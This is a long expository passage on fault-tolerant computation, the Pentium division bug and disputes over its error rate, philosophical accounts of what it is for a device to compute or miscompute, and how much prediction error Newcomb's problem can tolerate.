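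A real circuit also has to compute something, so the inputs of a gate may differ even when they are all correct. The errors can then add, up to ε + 3η. Von Neumann's proof therefore alternates voting with computing, so that each round of voting makes the inputs reliable enough for the next computing step. This requires ε to be below 0.73 percent, and a majority gate as noisy as gate A would be slightly above that limit. Von Neumann points out that this figure has no deeper significance and that extra rounds of voting could raise it, whereas the limit of 1/6 is essential to the method. The three votes must be independent, so each needs its own copy of everything that came before. The number of parts therefore roughly triples with every layer of the circuit, and 14 layers multiply it by almost five million.

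His more practical scheme, multiplexing, carries each bit on a bundle of wires. The bundle counts as 1 if nearly all the wires are on and as 0 if nearly all are off, and anything in between is undecided. This is an abstraction map with a gap, like the voltage bands, but it combines many wires. After each computing step, a restoring step shuffles the wires and takes majority votes among groups of three. With perfect majority gates, a bundle in which 21.2 percent of the wires are wrong comes out with 11.6 percent wrong. Shuffling is needed because wires that branch from the same gate share its errors.

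Suppose a bundle has 100 wires, each independently wrong 1 percent of the time, and that it counts as 1 if at least 90 are on. A model that predicts the value of every wire gets at least one wrong 63 percent of the time. A model that predicts only the bundle's bit fails when more than ten wires are wrong, which happens about six times in a billion. The coarser description is far more accurate than the detailed one, and more accurate than a description of any single wire. This advantage disappears if the components are too noisy, because the share of wrong wires then moves closer to one half with every step, until the bundle counts as neither 0 nor 1.

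### How much noise a circuit can bear

Later researchers asked for the exact noise level above which no method can make computation reliable. Most of their answers concern formulas, circuits in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate. Here a circuit computes reliably if its output is more likely to be correct than a guess by at least a fixed margin, however many inputs the function has.

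Unger (2007) reports in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* that Hajek and Weller established the noise threshold for three-input gates. It is exactly 1/6, so no design can beat the limit that majority voting had already suggested. Evans and Schulman extended the result to all odd numbers of inputs. The two-input case, the most common in practice, was harder because a two-input gate can't take a balanced majority vote. Evans and Pippenger showed that formulas of noisy NAND gates can compute any function if every gate fails with the same probability below (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9 percent. They also showed that NAND gates alone can't do better, at least if the inputs are noisy as well. Unger then proved that the limit holds for every kind of two-input gate, even with noise-free inputs.

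| Inputs per gate | Exact threshold for formulas | Known upper limit for any circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |

The last column comes from another result by Evans and Schulman. Unger conjectured that for two-input gates the lower figure applies to all circuits.

Unger's proof follows the influence of a single input bit through the formula, measured by how much flipping the bit changes the probability of a 0 on each wire. A noisy gate can increase this influence. For example, if an OR gate fails 10 percent of the time and both of its inputs carry an influence of 0.1, its output can carry 0.128. He therefore weights the influence on each wire by a factor that depends on how often the wire is 0. At or above the threshold, the weighted influence shrinks at every gate until it is negligible. A function of many bits needs long paths from some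 inputs to the output, so those inputs have almost no influence on the output.

The threshold depends on the kind of noise and how many values each wire can carry. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* lists a threshold of at least 1/6 for formulas with noisy AND gates and perfect XOR gates. Tan, Ho and Chuang's *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) allows wires to carry three values and uses the third to signal an error, much as hardware simulators use X. Two-input gates can then compute Boolean functions reliably with noise of up to 1/6, almost twice the limit for two values.

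Gate A's noise level of 1 percent is well below all these thresholds, so large enough circuits of NAND gates with that much noise can compute any function reliably. Majority voting doesn't help gate B, because three copies of it all give the same wrong answer whenever both inputs are 1.

### Five missing entries in the Pentium

In 1994 the public learned that millions of computers had a fault like gate B's. Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, with the same wrong answer each time the same division was run.

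The chip uses a version of long division in base 4. At each step, it looks up the next digit of the quotient in a table, using the first few bits of the divisor and of the current remainder. The digits run from −2 to 2. A negative digit can correct an earlier digit that was slightly too high, just as 29 can be written as 3 tens minus 1, so the table can be fairly coarse. Five of its 2,048 entries are 0 but should be 2. Edelman (1997) explains in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* that this error is too large for later digits to correct.

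Intel said that a script had left out the five entries when it transferred the table to the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which examines the table's transistors under a microscope, reports 16 missing entries, of which 11 do no harm. All 16 lie along one edge of the table. To save time, the chip adds up the remainder only roughly before each lookup, so the remainder can appear to be an eighth too low. To allow for this, the designers had to lower some of the table's boundaries by an eighth, but not the top one. Lowering the top one too would remove exactly the entries that are missing, which points to a mathematical mistake rather than a copying error, as Pratt (1995) had already suspected in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*.

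Five of the table's 2,048 entries are bad, but only about one division in 9 billion goes wrong for random numbers. The chip can reach a bad entry only from the entry just below it, and only if the divisor contains a run of six ones at a particular place. Edelman also proves that the chip can't reach a bad entry before the ninth step, so the leading digits of the quotient are always right. The description "this chip divides" is far more accurate than the chip's table, this time because the faulty states are hard to reach.

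The largest known error occurs in 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727. The correct answer is 1.33382045, but the chip returns 1.33373907 (Nicely, 2011, *Pentium FDIV flaw*). If every wrong answer counts as an error of 1, the Pentium's worst-case error is 1, and so is its Jensen–Shannon distance from a perfect divider for this pair of numbers. If we measure the error as a fraction of the correct answer, the worst case is 0.00006. If every wrong answer again counts as 1, the expected error for random numbers is about 0.0000000001.

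Random testing is a poor way to find such a fault. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error, an evaluator needs about 3/p tests, where p is the probability of an error on each test. Here that means 27 billion random divisions. Deliberately testing every part of the chip might also have missed the fault because, as Pratt notes, engineers who believe a table entry is unreachable won't design a test that reaches it.

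### Once in 27,000 years, or every 24 days

Intel told customers that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, assuming random numbers and 1,000 divisions a day (the rounded figures give closer to 25,000 years). IBM Research (1994) put the interval at 24 days, and IBM stopped selling computers with the chip. The companies disagreed about which divisions people perform and how many, not about what the chip did with any given pair of numbers.

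IBM's researchers argued that the numbers in a spreadsheet are not random. The dangerous divisors lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27, or just below one of those numbers multiplied or divided by a power of 2. Ordinary arithmetic produces them surprisingly often. For example, 4.1 − 1.1 comes out slightly below 3 on a computer, because binary fractions can't represent 4.1 and 1.1 exactly. The researchers estimated that one divisor in 1,000 is at risk, and that dividing by it gives an error for one number in 100,000. That makes one error in 100 million divisions, 90 times Intel's estimate. In one of their examples, a contractor's yearly income after tax comes out as $43,690.53 instead of $43,690.67.

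The rest of the gap comes from the number of divisions. IBM assumed 15 minutes of continuous calculation a day at nearly 5,000 divisions a second, or 4.2 million a day, which is 4,200 times Intel's figure. This assumption affects IBM's conclusion far more than the one about which numbers people use, and it is also the weaker of the two. Gwennap objected in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (December 1994) that a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates, and repeating a correct division on this chip can't produce an error. He also thought IBM's error rate was an extreme upper bound because it ignored how often people divide by whole numbers, which are safe.

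Combining IBM's error rate with Intel's 1,000 divisions a day gives each user about one error every 270 years. That seems a more reasonable upper estimate for office work, although it still rests on guesses. But Gwennap estimated that Intel had shipped four to five million of the chips, and at that rate they would together make about 45 errors a day.

Pratt shows that users can learn little from a single error rate. He started a database with only the number 1 and kept combining its entries by random additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. About one division in 4 million went wrong. When he instead subtracted a millionth from whole numbers up to 100 and divided the results by one another, one division in 400 was off by at least a millionth of the right answer. Changing the inputs raised the same chip's expected error by a factor of more than 20 million. Errors in the database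 also spread to later results. After a long quiet period, a new error combined with the remains of an old one, and about 1,700 wrong results followed before the burst died out. Edelman thinks calculating the risk to the whole population of users may well be infeasible.

Nicely, the mathematician who made the flaw public, mostly agreed with Intel that it hardly mattered. He had found it while adding the reciprocals of prime numbers on several computers, when a Pentium and an older 486 gave different results. His main evidence was that none of roughly a million users had noticed the flaw in over a year. This is good evidence that the errors rarely caused visible trouble, but weaker evidence that they were rare, because the chip gives no sign that an answer is wrong. Gwennap considered this lack of warning the most worrying feature of the flaw. He estimated that the processor's hardware would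 fail about once in 200 years, far more often than Intel's figure for the flaw, but such failures usually crash the computer. He advised engineers, whose programs might perform 100 million divisions a day and so produce an error every three months, to get a corrected chip.

Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. In December 1994 it gave in and offered a replacement to everyone, at a cost of $475 million.

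Nicely recommends running important calculations twice, preferably on different processors with different software, because different designs are less likely to fail on the same inputs. The Pentium's flaw also had a remedy that required less computation, since engineers knew exactly which divisors were dangerous. A program could check each divisor and, if it was at risk, multiply both the dividend and the divisor by 15/16 before dividing. The quotient stays the same, and the new divisor never leads to a missing entry.

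## A broken calculator: when a faulty device still computes its function

Intel's customers thought of the Pentium as a chip that divides, with a flaw. Its behaviour also exactly fits another description, in which the chip computes a function that equals division for nearly all pairs of numbers and differs slightly for the rest. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out "implementation", and they disagree about what makes one such description right and the other wrong.

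Two pocket calculators each add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so there are 10,000 possible pairs. The noisy calculator prints a wrong sum once in 10,000 additions, whenever a stray electrical pulse disturbs it. The stuck calculator always prints 115 for 57 + 68 and adds the other 9,999 pairs correctly. If all pairs are equally likely, both have the same error rate. We can define bent addition as the function that gives 115 for 57 and 68 and the ordinary sum for every other pair. The stuck calculator computes bent addition without error. So why do we say it adds badly?

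### Mappings that fit anything

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that a system implements a computation if we can map its physical states to computational states so that changes in one match changes in the other. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* shows how little this requires. A rock in the morning sun warms from temperature T to T + 1, T + 2 and T + 3. If T and T + 2 count as 0, and T + 1 and T + 3 count as 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, like a NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input.

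Putnam himself argued in 1988 that, on such a definition, every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states) that has no inputs or outputs. John Searle argued in 1992 that an observer can interpret any sufficiently complex object as carrying out any computation. These arguments raise the triviality worry, which is that if everything computes everything, we learn nothing about a device from hearing that it adds.

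If any mapping is allowed, no output has to count as an error, either. A calculator is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so someone who sees the noisy calculator print a wrong sum can map that state to the correct sum. Jack Copeland objected in 1996 that whoever constructs such a mapping after the fact is doing the computation that the device was supposed to do.

Putnam accepted that a system's inputs and outputs limit which automata it can count as. Once we fix how to read a calculator's keys and display, it can count only as an automaton that gives the same outputs as the calculator for the same inputs, although its internal steps remain open to interpretation. The calculator can then get sums wrong again, but only relative to the reading we fixed.

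### What the device would have done

David Chalmers responded to the triviality worry by adding two demands. First, the mapping must hold even for states and inputs that never occurred, with each physical state causing the next. Second, the system must have a separate part for each component of the computation. The rock fails the first demand because it would not warm up from T in the evening, and because the sun, not the rock's temperature, causes the warming.

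The first demand, applied strictly, disqualifies every real machine. A device that implements addition would have to print 125 whenever somebody enters 57 + 68. The noisy calculator fails to do this during a pulse, and even a well-made new calculator fails if its battery is nearly flat or it has overheated. Exact abstraction has the same problem because it requires agreement in every context.

Requiring the right transitions only under normal conditions is a partial remedy. The noisy calculator then implements addition, provided that pulses count as abnormal. But the stuck calculator prints 115 even under the best conditions, so it still implements bent addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise concludes that, on causal accounts in general, a computer that should compute a function f but gives a different result counts as computing some other function g.

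In 2024, Anderson and Piccinini proposed a newer restriction, which requires every physical state that maps to a given computational state to be equally informative about what the system will compute next. The rock fails because its exact temperature reveals which of the two 0s it has reached. Applied strictly, this condition would also exclude a noisy calculator whose errors came from leftover charge in its circuit, because a physicist could predict a wrong sum by measuring the charge, but nobody could from the two numbers alone. The stuck calculator passes, again as a device for bent addition, because every physical state that represents 57 and 68 leads to 115.

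### Implementation as exact abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define implementation with the tools of causal abstraction. A system implements a computation if it meets these conditions:

1. We can describe both the system and the computation as causal models.
2. A reversible translation, from some permitted class, divides the system's state into a new set of variables.
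3. The computation is an exact, constructive abstraction of the translated system.

One example shows why the translation matters. The computation is the earlier comparison of two pairs of objects, where B₁ is whether the first pair matches, B₂ is whether the second does, and the output is whether B₁ equals B₂. One circuit has a part D₁ that computes B₁, but no part that computes B₂. Its other internal part, D₂, computes the output directly from all four inputs. B₂ can still be recovered, because it is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. With this translation the circuit implements the computation, but the interventions become complicated. To set B₁ to 1, an experimenter has to fix D₁ at 1 and also rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the last two inputs.

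If we permit every translation, the triviality worry returns, because the theorem of Sutter and colleagues then implies that almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept this. They keep a liberal notion of implementation but a stricter one of explanation, since an algorithm is a good explanation only if it helps predict what the system will do in untested cases. For example, if a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces, the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ predicts that the child will also succeed with arrows that point up or down.

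Their definition does not allow for small errors. They imagine a network that almost implements the matching algorithm but treats one unequal pair as equal. They conclude that, strictly speaking, the network implements a modified algorithm that includes the mistake. By the same reasoning, the stuck calculator implements bent addition. A footnote mentions that the theory extends to approximate abstraction. They regard the choice between an exact but odd algorithm and an approximate but familiar one as a question about explanation.

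The familiar algorithm may be a better description of the faulty calculator for two reasons. It is simpler, and simple hypotheses may predict better in general. Also, a larger system that contains the calculator may treat the unexpected answer as an error and push the calculator towards the familiar algorithm.

Favoring the simpler function gives the expected result for the stuck calculator, because addition needs no special clause for 57 and 68. But it gives the wrong result for the AND gate with the burnt-out transistor. "Always 0" is simpler than AND and describes the broken gate perfectly, so simplicity gives us no reason to call it a bad AND gate.

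### A square with a tolerance

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014), in *When does a physical system compute?*, include a tolerance in their definition. Their framework, abstraction/representation theory, also uses a square, but its bottom edge is the physical device itself, not a causal model of it. To find 57 + 68, a person encodes the abstract problem by pressing keys. The circuit moves from one physical state to another, and the person decodes the display as a number. The square commutes if this number matches the result of the abstract addition.

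In practice, Horsman and colleagues require only that the two results differ by less than some ε, whose size depends on the context. Their examples come from experiments, which they describe with the same square. A student measuring a well-studied device for an assignment can tolerate a larger ε than a team checking whether it has found the Higgs boson.

Horsman and colleagues define computing as running a physical device to predict the outcome of an abstract process. This requires a well-tested theory of the device, a settled way of encoding and decoding, at least one basic operation, and squares that commute in the situations where people will use the device. The definition excludes mappings constructed after the fact, because someone who must see the final state before choosing the mapping has not predicted anything.

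Whether the two calculators pass depends on the distance we choose. If we use the difference between the printed number and the true sum, the stuck calculator is off by 10 for one pair, 57 and 68. It still computes addition for a shop that never needs to add that pair, because every relevant square commutes exactly, but not for an accountant who needs exact totals and may enter any pair.

The noisy calculator can go wrong on any pair but rarely does, so comparing probabilities suits it better than limiting the size of an error. The total variation distance between its results and the correct sum is 0.0001 for every pair. For the stuck calculator, the distance is 1 for one pair and 0 for the others. With a tolerance of 0.001 on every pair, the noisy calculator would pass and the stuck one would fail, although both make mistakes equally often on random inputs.

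If the error is too large, Horsman and colleagues conclude that the device is not computing at all. In their view, redesigning the device at that point is engineering, while revising the theory of it is experiment. Their account leaves little room for a device that computes badly. They mention the Pentium's flaw as a reminder that even well-understood machines have bugs, but they don't discuss whether the chip was still computing when it returned a wrong quotient.

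### Who sets the tolerance

On this theory, a system computes only if a user encodes the problem and decodes the result. The user need not be human or conscious. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, apply this to thermostats, steam-engine governors and other control systems, and conclude that all of them compute. In a heating system, the thermostat is the computer and the heater is its user. The thermostat computes from the current temperature whether the heater should be on.

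Here the square can't commute perfectly, because the room's temperature keeps changing while the thermostat works. Its signal is always based on a slightly outdated temperature. If the delay is short, the signal is still good enough to control the room, and the next temperature reading corrects the remaining error. Older analogue computers had no such correction, so their errors could accumulate.

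Horsman and colleagues describe a heater as a proxy for the engineer who designed the system, because the heater has no preferences about the room's temperature. The engineer presumably decides whether half a degree matters. Engineers also decide what counts as an error in machines that check themselves. The Apollo Guidance Computer tested the parity of each word it loaded from memory, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Engineers had chosen which parity was right, and the computer corrected errors by going back to an earlier state when the parity was wrong.

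In their 2014 paper, Horsman and colleagues argue that it is an objective fact whether anybody uses a device to compute, by encoding problems in it and decoding the results. Someone watching a student with a calculator can form a hypothesis about whether the student is doing this, and test it. If a cat walks across a keyboard and happens to type a program that solves a differential equation, the cat isn't solving the equation, whatever an observer may think.

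That reply shows that the existence of a user is not a matter of opinion, but it doesn't cover the choice of ε. If two students enter the same sums in the same way but need different accuracy, the same calculator can compute addition for one and not for the other. On this theory, computing is therefore relative to a user but not subjective, because anyone who knows what the user needs can check whether the calculator provides it.

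### Five standards for one wrong sum

Gualtiero Piccinini judges a device by its purpose. On his account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have the function of carrying out a computation, and it miscomputes when it malfunctions. An artefact's function comes from the goals of its designers or users, and an organ's function comes from its contribution to survival. Both calculators are meant to add, so both miscompute when they print a wrong sum. This verdict doesn't depend on the error rate, so a calculator that was usually wrong would still be a broken adder.

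A device can fall short of its purpose in several ways. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classify malfunction, as philosophers usually understand it, as only one type of miscomputation. They distinguish errors of functioning, in which part of the machine fails, from errors of design. In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2020) lists five standards from Piccinini's work. The table adds an example of how each could apply to the stuck calculator's answer.

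| Standard | How 57 + 68 could come out as 115 |
|---|---|
| The designer's intentions | The circuit plan mishandles this pair |
| The designer's blueprint | The plan is right, but the factory left out a connection |
| What the factory actually built | A part has failed since the calculator was new |
| The intended program | The program contains a wrong instruction |
| Correct use | The user typed 57 + 58 by mistake |

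The user sees the same result in every row, but the remedies differ. The Pentium belongs in the first row if its designers made a mathematical mistake, and perhaps in the second if, as Intel said, a script lost entries from the chip's lookup table.

### Is there any miscomputation?

Dewhurst argues that none of the five cases is a miscomputation. If the designer, factory, programmer or user makes a mistake, the mistake is theirs, and the device correctly computes whatever its structure and instructions determine. In the remaining case, a part fails later. If that stops the device from working altogether, it isn't computing, so it can't be computing wrongly.

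The hardest case for Dewhurst is a fault that leaves the device running. Suppose an AND gate becomes so sensitive that one high input turns on its output. It is now an OR gate. This is a malfunction, since the gate no longer does what its designer wanted. But the gate's physical structure, not the designer's intention, determines which rule it follows, and it follows the new rule as reliably as it followed the old one. In the same way, the stuck calculator correctly computes bent addition.

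The argument works less well for the noisy calculator. In Dewhurst's view, a physical fault either stops the computation or changes the rule. A pulse that lasts a millionth of a second doesn't stop the calculator, and it leaves the circuit unchanged. It seems more natural to say that the calculator has one stable rule and occasionally fails to follow it, which is very close to what people mean by miscomputation. To say instead that it follows a different rule during the pulse, we would have to infer that rule from the wrong result, just as someone fits a mapping to a rock after the fact.

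Dewhurst accepts that the word may do no harm in informal use, but worries that a single label hides differences that matter to whoever has to repair the machine.

### What a device computes and what it should compute

Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, agrees that a device's own structure determines what it computes, but argues that what it should compute depends on things outside it, such as a designer's goals, its evolutionary history or its role in a larger system. A device miscomputes when it computes one function but should have computed another. The stuck calculator miscomputes because it computes bent addition when it should add.

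This separation affects how we read a device's voltages. Suppose a healthy device treats 3 volts or less as 0 and more than 5 volts as 1, and should output 0 when both inputs are 1. A damaged device of the same type treats everything up to 6 volts alike and responds differently only above 8 volts. It receives 6 volts on both inputs and outputs 3 volts. By the healthy device's bands, it has correctly turned 1 and 1 into 0, so the output doesn't reveal the damage. Tucker instead uses the bands that the damaged device itself distinguishes, by which it has turned 0 and 0 into 0, and its mistake is grouping 6 volts with 3. In causal abstraction terms, the device's own structure determines the abstraction map for what it does, while the map for what it should do comes from an outside standard.

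Tucker holds that some broken devices don't compute at all. If the inputs make no difference to the output, or if the output for a given input is entirely random, there is no computation and therefore no miscomputation. The gate with the burnt-out transistor always outputs 0 whatever its inputs, so on his view it is neither a bad AND gate nor a good "always 0" gate.

The noisy calculator lies between perfect order and complete randomness, and Tucker sets such cases aside. For simplicity, he assumes that a device always does what its structure disposes it to do, and that no computation involves chance. But he mentions masking, an idea that could be extended to the noisy calculator. A vase packed in Styrofoam doesn't break when it falls, but it is still fragile, because the packaging only masks its fragility. Similarly, a pulse from outside may mask the calculator's disposition to add. The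 noisy calculator would then have the right structure but occasionally perform badly, unlike the stuck calculator, which has the wrong structure. This is harder to defend if the noise comes from a loose contact inside the calculator, since the contact is part of its structure.

Dewhurst is willing to explain what people call miscomputation as a mismatch between what a device does and what it should do, but would reserve the word "computation" for what the device actually does. The two philosophers agree on every fact about the stuck calculator, so their disagreement is largely about words.

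### Kripke's problem

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) explains why the standard has to come from outside. Kripke's main example is also the sum 57 + 68. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Their past answers all fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke asks what makes it true that this person was adding.

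One might reply that the person was disposed to answer 125 if anybody had asked. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as regularly forgetting to carry. If dispositions determined the rule, these people would be correctly following a rule that includes the mistake, and systematic errors would be impossible. We can't ignore the dispositions to make mistakes, because we would first need to know which answers are mistakes.

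Kripke makes the same point about machines. Whether a slipping gear or a melting wire is a malfunction depends on what the designer intended, because another designer might have wanted exactly that behaviour. Suppose a company builds a calculator identical to the stuck one and sells it to schools, with the error included deliberately to teach pupils to check their results. The two calculators would give the same answer to every input and respond the same way to every intervention. Yet the original is faulty and the school version works as intended, so altering the school version to print 125 would break it.

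More detailed knowledge of the device therefore can't settle the matter. The counterfactuals Chalmers requires are the same for both calculators, and bent addition is an exact abstraction of both. Dewhurst accepts that a structure cannot be wrong by itself and gives up the notion of miscomputation. Anyone who wants to keep that notion has to add an external standard, as Piccinini and Tucker do.

Kripke would ask what makes it true that the designer meant addition and not quaddition, so the designer's intention is not a complete answer to him. The problem is less troubling in practice for a calculator with only 10,000 possible inputs, because the manufacturer could write down the correct result for each one.

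### Where a graded error can help

If we choose the high-level model with the lowest abstraction error, we correctly get addition for the noisy calculator, since no other function from pairs to sums fits its behaviour better. For the stuck calculator, we get a version of addition altered to match the fault, with an error of zero. Even when deviations are random, the most common output may not be the correct one. For example, a rare payout is not a mistake if a casino designed the machine to pay out once in 10,000 games.

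A threshold doesn't solve this problem. Suppose we say that a device computes any function it matches on at least 9,999 of the 10,000 pairs. The stuck calculator then computes addition, as we wanted, but it also computes bent addition and every other function that differs from bent addition on a single pair. If results can range from 0 to 198, that is almost two million functions. The threshold is useful only if something else has already singled out addition.

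| Account | What singles out addition | Role of a graded error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | nothing | none, because some mapping always fits |
| Chalmers | nothing beyond the device's causal structure | none in the strict version |
| Geiger and colleagues | simplicity, prediction or correction by a larger system | can help to compare explanations, but not to establish implementation |
| Horsman and colleagues | the problem that the user encodes | part of the definition, as ε |
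| Piccinini | the device's purpose | can measure how badly the device serves its purpose |
| Dewhurst | nothing in the device, only people's wishes | can measure how far the device disappoints them |
| Tucker | a standard outside the device | can measure the gap between what it does and what it should do |

Even a clear standard doesn't determine how much error is acceptable. Knowing that a calculator is meant to add doesn't tell us whether one wrong sum in 10,000 is too many. A teacher estimating the cost of a school trip will hardly notice an error of 10, but a pharmacist adding up doses might harm a patient with the same error.

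## An imperfect predictor: how much error a decision can bear

A pharmacist who knows how much harm a wrong dose does can work out how reliable a calculator needs to be. We can do a similar calculation for a predictor that computes a person's decision, using Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. They can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). The predictor has already examined the person and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that they would one-box.

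Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would be the best news about one's winnings, which is normally one-boxing. Causal decision theory recommends the choice with the best effects, which is taking both boxes, because neither choice can now change what is in the opaque box and taking both gains an extra $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a third approach, in which agents treat their decision as the output of a mathematical function that turns beliefs and goals into a choice, and ask which output would lead to the best result. If the predictor works by modelling the agent accurately, its forecast depends on the same function. The agent should reason as if a different output would have meant a different forecast, although the choice doesn't cause the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of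 the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too.

Correlation alone isn't this kind of dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris wouldn't have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. Or suppose an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking wouldn't protect anyone from cancer, because the lesion doesn't model the smoker's decision.

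Yudkowsky and Soares write that an imperfect model leaves the dependence "weakened, but not eliminated". *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) discusses an agent whose psychological twin runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, but leaves to future work the question of what makes two algorithms similar.

In Newcomb's problem, the low-level model describes the person's brain and the predictor's machinery. In the high-level model, a single variable, the output of the person's decision function, determines both the choice and the forecast. We can then ask how inaccurate the high-level model can be before one-boxing stops being the better choice. No published work appears to apply a formal abstraction error to this problem, so the calculations below are new illustrations, except those attributed to a named author.

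### Two ways for a copy to go wrong

First suppose that the predictor runs a copy of the agent's function, but the copy's output flips with probability ε. The expected winnings are

one box: (1 − ε) × $1,000,000
two boxes: $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000

One-boxing is better if ε is less than 0.4995. With an error rate of 1 percent, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, had already found the equivalent threshold for evidential decision theory, an average reliability of 0.5005, and remarked that this is not a very high standard.

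Now suppose instead that the predictor runs the agent's function perfectly with probability q. Otherwise it ignores the agent and fills the box with some fixed probability p. The expected winnings are

one box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × p × $1,000,000
two boxes: $1,000 + (1 − q) × p × $1,000,000

The last terms are the same, so p doesn't affect the comparison, and one-boxing is better if q is more than 0.001. One-boxing is therefore still better when the predictor ignores the agent 99.8 percent of the time.

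The thresholds 0.4995 and 0.001 can describe the same predictor. A predictor with q = 0.001 that tosses a fair coin whenever it ignores the agent is wrong 49.95 percent of the time. In both models, one-boxing is better if it raises the probability of a full box by more than $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.001. This increase, which we can call the predictor's responsiveness, is 1 − 2ε in the first model and q in the second. An "error of 40 percent" therefore means little without the error model. A 40 percent chance of flipping gives a responsiveness of 0.2, while a 40 percent chance of ignoring the agent gives 0.6.

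The tolerable error also depends on the prizes. The table keeps the large prize at $1,000,000 and varies the small one.

| Small prize | One-boxing is better if the copy flips with probability below | or if the predictor runs the function with probability above |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.4995 | 0.001 |
| $100,000 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| $500,000 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $900,000 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

A copy that flips 10 percent of the time is thus good enough for the first three rows and too poor for the last.

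Other decisions can bear far less error. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes a person who must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right one costs $100. The left one is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if it expected the person to take the right one. The predictor says in a note that the bomb is there. It errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, so people disposed to take the left box whatever the note says almost never find a bomb, and functional decision theory recommends taking it. If the predictor's simulation of the person also included the note, and the person values survival at $10 million, this policy is better than paying only when the error rate is below $100 / $10,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. The limit for the original boxes was almost 1 in 2.

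MacAskill rejects the recommendation at any error rate, because the person can see the bomb and knows for certain which choice is worse. Abram Demski, who defends functional decision theory in the comments on the critique, compares this objection to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet taken at excellent odds. They disagree about whether to judge a choice by the odds before the note appeared or by what the person knows now, so a better estimate of ε would not resolve the dispute.

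### Why causal decision theorists reject both calculations

Both sets of formulas let the probability of a full box change with the agent's choice. A causal decision theorist uses a single probability, p, for both choices:

one box: p × $1,000,000
two boxes: $1,000 + p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is, and the predictor's error rate doesn't affect this difference. Lewis says he would take the thousand however reliable the prediction was. For him, a tolerable error of 0.4995 marks where evidential and causal theories begin to disagree, not where one-boxing becomes rational.

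On Neal's view in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the way a predictor works can matter more than its accuracy. He defends the causal answer, taking both boxes, for predictors that somebody could build today, which would rely on statistical patterns in how different groups of people choose. He makes an exception for predictors that are almost always right, which he argues could only work by simulating the person's thoughts. He also argues that the simulation would be conscious if consciousness depends only on how a mind functions. Somebody deciding how many boxes to take could then not tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. If they were the simulation, their decision would cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so even causal decision theory recommends one-boxing.

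### Three predictors that are right 90 percent of the time

Suppose that 90 percent of the people who enter the room one-box, and the predictor always predicts "one box", so it is right 90 percent of the time. If we treated it as a copy that flips 10 percent of the time, we would value one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. But the opaque box is always full, so anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000.

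Neal mentions a related objection by the philosopher Isaac Levi, that a predictor can be accurate overall without being accurate for each choice. Neal therefore requires the same accuracy for people who take one box and people who take two. Lewis instead averages the accuracies for the two groups. The constant predictor is right about all the one-boxers and none of the two-boxers, so its average is exactly 0.5, just under Lewis's threshold of 0.5005.

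This correction doesn't detect every predictor that ignores the agent's function. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. Suppose half the participants are Scottish and half are English, and that 90 percent of the Scots one-box and 90 percent of the English two-box. The predictor is right 90 percent of the time for each choice. But an English person who decides to one-box is still English, so the box is empty.

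To detect this, we have to intervene on the decision. Let e₁ be the probability of a wrong forecast when we set the output of the participants' decision function to "one box", and e₂ the same probability when we set it to "two boxes". The responsiveness is 1 − (e₁ + e₂). With the original prizes, one-boxing is therefore better if e₁ + e₂ is less than 0.999. The table compares these two predictors with a copy that flips 10 percent of the time.

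| Predictor | Right overall | Lewis's average | e₁ | e₂ | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts "one box" | 90% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes by nationality | 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Copy that flips 10% of the time | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

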